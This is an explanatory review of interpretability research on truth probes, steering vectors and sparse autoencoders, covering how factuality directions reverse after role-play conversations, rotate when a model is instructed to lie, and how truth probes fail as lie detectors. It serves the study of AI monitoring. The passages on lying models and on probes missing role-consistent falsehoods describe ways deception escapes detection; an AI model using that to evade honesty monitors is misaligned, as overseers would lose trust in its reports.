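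A single direction can also represent a concept clearly in one context but fail to do so in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this without SAEs. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise factual answers in Gemma 3 27B.

They used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" For each question, they inserted "yes" and "no" in turn, as if the model had given that answer, and recorded the residual stream on that word. The probe was a logistic regression, whose weights define a direction. The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising "yes".

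To summarise how well the direction separates the answers, Lampinen and colleagues used a margin score:

margin = sum over all questions of [φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer. If the factual answer scores 3 and the non-factual one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 5. Lowering both scores equally does not change the margin.

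In the first test, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question. Two reversed answers follow as examples. Before this exchange, the direction cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers. Afterwards, the margin was negative, so the non-factual answers lay further along the "factual" direction. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and both results also appeared in another model, Qwen3 14B.

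One explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that its direction had to work in both. They used this probe for the main experiments.

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions throughout both conversations, but it became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

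The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives its accuracy in each context:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not applicable |
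| Chakras | 77.8% | not applicable | not applicable | 0% |

People can disagree about what counts as a factual answer about a model's consciousness, which is one reason for including the chakras conversation. The reversal was also similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so scripting the model's replies did not cause it.

The model's role seems to matter more than the topic. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one insisted that they were conscious and the other denied it, and the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. But the margin hardly changed after the model wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had somewhat more effect, but much less than the conversations did. When the researchers extended the chakras conversation with a turn where the model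 criticised its earlier replies, the margin for questions about chakras partly recovered.

The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations because each needs its own set of questions.

They also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour. They used a separate direction, found on the last token before the answer, that predicts whether the correct answer is "yes". With no earlier text, adding this direction made the model more likely to say "yes", as intended. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "no" more likely for questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it worked much as it had with no earlier text. A researcher who tested only the consciousness conversation would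 have wrongly concluded that the direction was safe to use in long conversations.

### Did the direction move?

The reversed margins have at least three possible explanations. The model's direction for factuality may have moved, so the probe was reading the wrong one. The direction may have stayed the same while the model changed which answers it placed at each end. Or the probe may always have measured something that usually accompanies factuality, rather than factuality itself.

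The general questions are good evidence that the whole direction did not turn, because their margin should then have collapsed as well. A change limited to one topic is harder to rule out. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one or a few. The Gemma probe was trained on general questions, so it could have missed a separate direction for claims about chakras. Training another probe on such claims inside the conversation would show whether true and false answers were still separable.

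The third explanation clearly fits the first opposite-day test best, since the probe followed the answers the user had asked for. The retrained probe passed that test, but this does not prove that it measured factuality. In the two long conversations, it gave much the same results as the original probe, so the extra training may only have corrected for one unusual instruction.

The effects of arguments, stories and self-criticism suggest that the probe's direction instead represents something like "the right answer for the role I am playing". In most prompts the model plays a helpful assistant, so the right answer is also the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues favour a similar account, in which the model is playing a role and has not changed its beliefs.

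Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide evidence in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that role-play leaves a model's knowledge largely intact. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to play figures such as Charles Darwin. The model adopted the identity every time, but a truth probe still placed false claims from Darwin's day, such as that the "luminiferous aether" carries light, close to other false claims. The probe rated these claims slightly more true than false claims Darwin would have rejected, so the role had some effect.

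Sturgeon and colleagues also had models make a claim in character and then challenged it. Models fine-tuned on a character's answers defended the character's outdated beliefs 14% of the time and claims that are still true today 65% of the time. They often withdrew the outdated claim without dropping the character.

It is unclear why truth probes barely moved in this study but reversed in Gemma. The Gemma probe was applied to a one-word answer after a long conversation, while the Llama probe was applied to a complete statement after a short instruction. The choice of probe also matters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that truth probes often fail when a system prompt makes the model play a character with false beliefs, and that they rely on spurious correlations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions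 depend on the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the direction is fixed but was mislabelled. It kept separating answers to general questions, and the answers that switched sides were the ones the role required. The steering result is the main evidence against this, because the effect of adding a direction should not reverse if the direction keeps its meaning. But that experiment used a different direction on a different token, and the effect reversed in only one of the two conversations. Either way, the probe would be a poor lie detector, because it would fail to flag a false statement that suited the model's role.

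### Rotation from layer to layer

Lampinen and colleagues did not establish how the reversal happens inside the model. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism in a simpler case. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B either to be honest or to lie. For each instruction and layer, they computed a factuality direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

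The two factuality directions were almost parallel in the early layers, where true and false statements first separate. From around layer 9, the angle between them grew until they were nearly opposite in the late layers. The pattern held for many of the 156 instructions to lie that the researchers tried. It also appeared when they told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when they asked it to describe an object's location from another person's point of view. In the last case, it was the left-right direction that turned.

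Yang and colleagues infer that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction. At the layers where the two directions are at right angles, the direction has moved, and a probe trained on honest prompts could not distinguish true statements from false ones under the lying prompt. In the late layers, the direction has turned through 180 degrees, so it lies on its original line with the true and false ends reversed. This looks the same as if the direction had stayed in place and the statements had swapped sides.

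Yang and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model obeyed. When told to lie, the model in these cases was always about to call a true statement false, so the late-layer direction may represent the coming answer more than the truth. This would explain why the direction reverses.

Yang and colleagues looked for a cause by copying the average outputs of individual attention heads, which move information between tokens, from the lying prompts into the honest ones. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the change in the model's answers, and copying their outputs also rotated the factuality direction. The researchers conclude that the lying and the rotation probably have a common cause, but this does not show that the rotation produces the lie.

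The mechanism in long conversations may be different. In Gemma, the margin was already reversed at the first layers where the probe worked, so the probe showed no earlier stage with the facts in their usual places. But it read the activation on the answer, and the model may already have transformed the fact by then.

### Directions that turn during training

Changing a model's weights can also rotate a concept's direction. Sturgeon and colleagues trained new truth probes after several kinds of fine-tuning and compared their directions with the original probe's. After training on a few hundred answers written in character, the cosine similarity was at least 0.82 on average. It fell to 0.40 after Open Character Training, a more thorough method that works from a written description of a character's views. It was 0.58 in models with emergent misalignment, which behave badly in general after training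 on narrowly harmful data such as bad medical advice.

How far the direction rotated was a poor guide to how much the model's representation of which claims are true had changed. Character training rotated the direction more than emergent misalignment did, but emergent misalignment moved false claims furthest towards the true side, especially claims that denied or praised historical atrocities.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested a direction that separates reasoning problems from factual recall questions in a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Some researchers had proposed using such a direction as a fixed reference point during reinforcement learning. Nabi compared the model with a published version that had undergone this kind of training. The directions from the two models had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 across layers, yet each separated the two kinds of question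 almost perfectly in its own model.

Some of this difference may arise because many directions can make the same distinction. Within the original model, two standard methods of finding the direction agreed only to 0.85 on average, and to about 0.73 in the middle layers. A classifier that used only the words in the questions was also 96% accurate, so the direction may distinguish mathematical vocabulary from trivia and have little to do with reasoning. But the result does show that a researcher can still read a distinction from a model after training even when the old direction is not the best one for it.

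### Context that builds up over a text

The SAE loss is a sum over tokens, so training does not depend on their order or account for how activations change over a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that using this loss amounts to assuming that the latents on one token are independent of those on the next, and that the number of active features follows the same distribution throughout a text.

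Lubana and colleagues found that activations vary in more dimensions later in a text, possibly because the model has more information to represent. An SAE with a fixed k may therefore activate enough latents at the start of a document but too few at the end. They also found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of an activation.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

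activation = part predictable from earlier tokens + new part

An attention mechanism predicts part of each activation from earlier tokens, and an ordinary SAE encoder represents the rest. On Gemma-2-2B, this method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs did.

In stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and changed when a new event began. In chats, it separated the user's words from the assistant's. Standard SAE latents mostly followed rapid changes from word to word. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable part linked the words according to the correct reading, while standard SAE latents matched the misleading one.

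Some of the smoothness is built in, because an average over earlier tokens must change slowly. Lubana and colleagues ran a more demanding test on random sequences of words whose order followed a hidden map. They tried to change the model's predictions by replacing its current position on the map with another. This worked for four of nine positions when they used the predictable part and for none when they used the other methods.

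The two parts of Temporal Feature Analysis share a fixed dictionary of directions, but how it computes their strengths depends on context. It is therefore more an argument against treating tokens separately than against fixed directions. If the role a model is playing is part of the slowly changing context, such a method might help detect when a probe is about to become misleading, but nobody has yet tested this on conversations like those in the Gemma experiments.

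### Why steering works on some inputs and not on others

Steering is a demanding test of a fixed direction because it adds the same vector to every input. It often has little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun (2025) investigated why in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat.

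For each question, Braun recorded the activation with an answer that matched the target behaviour and subtracted the activation with an answer that did not. The steering vector was the average of 250 of these differences:

s = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₅₀) / 250

If the behaviour had one fixed direction, all the differences would point roughly the same way. Braun measured this agreement as the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector s. When the similarity was high, steering had larger effects on new questions and backfired less often. Steering also worked better when the activations for matching and non-matching answers overlapped less along s.

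Individual difference vectors can be fairly similar to their average, the steering vector s, even when they are not very similar to each other. If they all have the same length and the average cosine similarity between two of them is c, their average similarity to s is about √c. An average similarity of 0.5 to s therefore means that two typical differences have a similarity of about 0.25, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Adding s would then push many inputs mostly in directions that are irrelevant to them.

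Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The representation could be curved, or the dataset could combine several behaviours under one name. The experiment measured correlations in one model, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The agreement score is useful in either case because a researcher can calculate it before steering.

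Braun also built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, examples or the answer itself. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions, but they worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. So successful steering is weak evidence that a researcher has found the one direction the model uses for a behaviour.

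## Whether consistency is a reliable sign of interpretability

Nobody can read 100,000 latents by hand, so researchers would like an automatic sign of which ones mean something. Agreement between training runs is an obvious candidate, because a computer can measure it from the directions alone. Call a latent consistent if its direction recurs in independently trained dictionaries, and interpretable if a short description correctly predicts when it fires and what it does. If consistency were a perfect test, every latent would have both properties or neither. There are examples of all four combinations:

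| | Interpretable | Not interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The GPT-2 latent for the phrase "no longer" | The Gemini latent for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and Transformers toys |
| Not consistent | The Pythia latent for country names in Supreme Court citations | The GPT-2 latents that divide up the axis of massive activations, in a different way in each run |

The Supreme Court latent had an accurate explanation but no counterpart in the other run, so consistency is not necessary for interpretability.

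The evidence that consistency is not sufficient for interpretability is less direct. Most directions in the transformer latent's dictionary recurred in a second run, so the transformer latent probably did too. At least 32% of directions in the 512-latent Gemini dictionary must have recurred in the second run but been missing from some larger dictionary, most likely because they blend several concepts.

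The remaining evidence is correlational. In GPT-2, perfect explanation scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones. How much this correlation means depends on what the scores measure and on whether something else makes latents both easier to find again and easier to describe.

### How far to trust an interpretability score

Most studies measure interpretability with auto-interpretation scores. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 texts on which a latent is most active and writes a description of the latent. A separate copy then uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. If the true accuracy for a latent is 0.90, sampling 100 texts alone gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03.

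Averages over many latents are much steadier. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random choices in the evaluation. The average was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. To be significant at the 95% level, a difference between two SAEs that a researcher has scored once each must exceed about

2.78 × √2 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

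A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked several other benchmarks against artificial data with known features, but auto-interpretation cannot be checked this way because it needs features that someone can describe in words. The auto-interpretation score also could not reliably distinguish four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested parts.

Two other benchmarks did worse. Both remove the latents most closely linked to a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. When Chanin removed 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training had made the SAEs worse.

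### SAEs that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues tested the scores by preventing part of an SAE from learning. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and offsets learn. If this baseline does well on a benchmark, the benchmark does not require learned directions.
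- **Frozen encoder:** each latent responds to a random combination of the activation's coordinates. Training can change only its threshold and its decoder direction. A good result here means that a benchmark does not require learned firing patterns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. A good result means that a benchmark tolerates directions that have moved only a limited distance.

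The best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. For probing, which measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as sentiment, the figures were 0.69 and 0.72. For causal editing, in which researchers swap some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", they were 0.73 and 0.72. The edited model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French, and the score averages success at both.

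These comparisons use whichever baseline did best on each measure. The soft-frozen decoder had the best interpretability and editing scores, and the frozen decoder had the best probing score. No single baseline kept up on everything, as these results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 show:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
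| Soft-frozen decoder, similarity of at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, random directions that follow the spread of the activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

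Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match trained SAEs, which is too strong. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The interpretability gap of 0.03 is also larger than Chanin's threshold of 0.016, although that threshold comes from a different SAE. But the gaps are far smaller than one would expect if an SAE had to discover the model's own directions to score well.

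Some of the editing results are not very informative. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would always fail to make the model place Paris in Japan and would always leave the language unchanged. In a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so there was hardly any successful editing to compare.

### Can a soft-frozen SAE still learn?

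An obvious objection to the soft-frozen baseline is that it isn't really random. Write r for a latent's random starting direction. Under the 0.8 limit, training can move the latent as far as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, almost every feature is nearly at right angles to r, so the latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with whichever feature training selects. The encoder has no restriction at all and can learn exactly when that feature is present.

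Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match in direction, but a latent that has a similarity of 0.6 to a feature and fires when the feature is present still contains a good deal of information about it.

The results under tighter limits partly address the objection. At limits of 0.90 and 0.95, the highest possible similarity to a new feature falls to 0.44 and 0.31, yet editing scores fall only to 0.712 and 0.681. Completely freezing uniformly random directions lowers the editing score to 0.562, so the small learned part seems to matter. Probing scores don't follow this pattern, probably because they depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder can learn in all these versions.

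Auto-interpretation also ignores the decoder direction, so it is unsurprising that soft-frozen latents have good explanations. But they would score poorly on agreement between runs. Suppose two soft-frozen SAEs start from different random values, and each has a latent that has moved as far as possible towards the same feature. Even if the two latents fire on exactly the same texts and have the same accurate description, their similarity is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the threshold for a match.

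The frozen encoder result is harder to explain away, because training cannot change what its latents respond to, yet about 30% of them had interpretability scores above 0.7. This resembles the BERT experiment, in which annotators found patterns in the top sentences for most random directions. But 0.7 is well below the trained SAE's average of 0.90, so learned firing patterns clearly help.

### SAEs on untrained models

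An even stricter control is to randomise the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several kinds of random copy. Some copies had Pythia's weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and either kept the trained vectors that represent input tokens or randomised those too.

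Heap and colleagues scored the explanations by asking another language model whether a latent had fired on marked tokens. In many settings, random and trained models had similar scores. The gap was clearest in the smallest models and narrower in larger ones. In another control, they gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. So the scores depend on tokens having consistent vectors, but not necessarily on the model having learned anything.

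In Pythia-6.9B before training, one latent fired on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. A latent from another copy with random weights fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. Descriptions of such latents can be accurate, but they describe a string of letters rather than a concept the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues give a simple reason why a random model might preserve this structure. Suppose its input is a sparse sum of fixed directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

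Wx = (WD)z

After a matrix multiplication, the strengths are the same and the directions are still fixed, so an SAE may be able to recover them. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but toy experiments suggested that small random networks with a ReLU can also preserve sparse structure, or even add to it.

Heap and colleagues distinguished trained models from random ones with a better measure, which was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In random models, latents mostly responded to one token or a few. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some latents responded to many different tokens but still had accurate explanations.

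Agreement between runs also distinguishes trained models from random ones. In the random copy of GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, very few latents recurred across runs, even though their explanations could score highly. This is the best evidence that consistency provides information that an interpretability score does not.

It is also slightly puzzling, because the equation above suggests that a random model has fixed directions for several SAEs to find. One possible reason is that each run grouped the tokens differently, since GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents. If so, larger dictionaries could make a random model look more consistent, and consistency would be a weaker check on whether a model has learned anything.

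### Other reasons why latents recur

Common concepts are easier for an SAE to find again, and they may also be easier to describe because they provide more varied examples. This alone could produce a correlation. Suppose that 90% of 1,000 common latents recur and 80% have good descriptions, while for 1,000 rare latents the figures are 40% and 30%. Suppose also that within each group, recurring has no connection with being easy to describe. Then the share of recurring latents with good descriptions is

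(900 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.3) / 1,300 = 65%

For the latents that don't recur, it is

(100 × 0.8 + 600 × 0.3) / 700 = 37%

Consistency looks like a useful sign of interpretability here, but it adds nothing once we know how often a latent fires. So the higher scores of consistent latents would be better evidence if they also appeared among latents that fire equally often.

Frequency may matter less than this example suggests. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs from three random seeds on Pythia-70M and predicted from one run which latents would recur in the other two. They scored the predictions by the probability that a random recurring latent is rated above a random non-recurring one, so guessing scores 0.5. Frequency alone scored 0.61. Six statistics, including frequency, together scored 0.87, and removing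 frequency did not change that score.

This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that the rarest latents matched much less closely than the most common ones. But Lim and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. Song and colleagues found the worst matches among latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens. Frequency may therefore matter mostly for very rare latents, which also have the fewest examples to describe.

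The best single predictor of recurrence was how close a latent's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, with a score of 0.82. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. Accidental matches with unrelated neighbours seem unlikely to explain this, because the strengths of matched latents typically had a correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest candidate.

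The SAE's settings can also greatly affect the rate of agreement. In the same experiments, 64% of latents were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and only 3% with k = 256. Most latents in the k = 256 SAE never fired, but only about 16% of those that did were stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93% agreement for SAEs with 15 latents, which sort sentences of a model's reasoning into types. Broad categories like these are much easier to find again than 100,000 specific ones, so a rate of agreement means little unless the number of latents is also given.

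A shared starting point can produce agreement without any learning. Two frozen-decoder SAEs with the same random seed have identical directions, so all their latents match perfectly. An ordinary SAE can also stay close to its starting point for some time. After 5% of training, most directions in one of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had barely moved, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

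Using different seeds avoids this problem, but Lim and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues both used the same data in the same order for every run. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes latents easier to match, and that the agreement might not hold if the order changed between runs.

Massive activations could also produce a latent that recurs reliably but carries almost no information about what a text means. This would happen if a single latent pointed straight along their main axis, though TopK SAEs tend to split that axis among several latents that don't recur.

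### A sound test

A better test of interpretability would combine agreement between runs with sensitivity to new wording, causal effects in several contexts and a random control. For example, if a latent fires most strongly on sentences such as "I'm so sorry for the delay" and a researcher labels it "apologies", the test would check whether it also fires on apologies worded differently.

To check agreement, the researcher trains four more SAEs with different starting weights and data order. Matching decoder directions alone is not enough. Li showed this by copying SAEs, keeping every decoder direction but swapping the encoders between latents. Each pair had a cosine similarity of 1, yet none of 640 ablations carried over. A stricter rule, which Jedryszek and Crook also used, requires the encoder weights to match too.

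Suppose the apology latent has a counterpart in every run, with the same overall strength and a similarity of 0.93 in direction and 0.95 in firing. By Li's formula, the error from swapping one's ablation for the other's is 2 − 2 × 0.93 × 0.95 = 0.23 before later layers act on it. This is just below Li's limit of 0.25.

Next, the researcher writes new texts that separate the concept from the word "sorry". The same texts can test the random controls, which are an SAE on an untrained copy of the model and an SAE with a frozen encoder. An SAE with thousands of latents will contain some that fit a concept by chance, so the researcher must also search each control for its best latent. These invented results show how many of 200 texts of each kind activate the latent:

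| New texts | Apology latent | Best latent, untrained model | Best latent, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies with "sorry" | 184 | 200 | 120 |
| Apologies without "sorry" | 130 | 0 | 50 |
| "Sorry" in another sense, such as "a sorry state" | 20 | 200 | 70 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 30 |

The top examples for the apology latent and the untrained model's latent could be identical, and both latents might get excellent explanation scores. Only tests on apologies without "sorry" and on other uses of "sorry" show that the first latent tracks the concept of apology and the second tracks the word. The apology latent would be useful for finding apologies, but it misses 35% of those without "sorry", so its failure to activate would be poor evidence that a text contains no apology.

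Finally, the researcher removes the latent's contribution in different settings and measures how often the model apologises. Suppose the rate falls from 40% to 15% in emails and from 38% to 17% in customer service chats, but stays at 35% in long role-play conversations. Suppose also that removing random latents of similar strength has no effect in any setting. The label "apologies" is then justified for emails and chats, but not for role-play, where the model must produce apologies another way. Repeating the removal with the matching latents from the other runs would show whether this pattern comes from the model or from one SAE.

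Li's experiment on vision models comes closest to this combination because it combines agreement between runs, ablations and random controls. Depending on the setting, 50, 211 or 368 of the 640 latents had ablation effects that carried over to all four other SAEs. However, Li measured the effects on more photographs from the same collection, so the experiment did not test a change of context.

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, which the method of Lim and colleagues could reduce. Their classifier, trained on Pythia-70M, predicted which latents would recur in Pythia-410M almost as well as one trained on Pythia-410M itself (0.82 compared with 0.83). On GPT-2 it did worse than guessing until they rescaled the six statistics to suit the new model, after which it reached 0.77. A researcher could use such predictions to decide which latents to test first. Using them to discard latents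 would be a mistake, because some interpretable latents don't recur, such as the one for Supreme Court citations.
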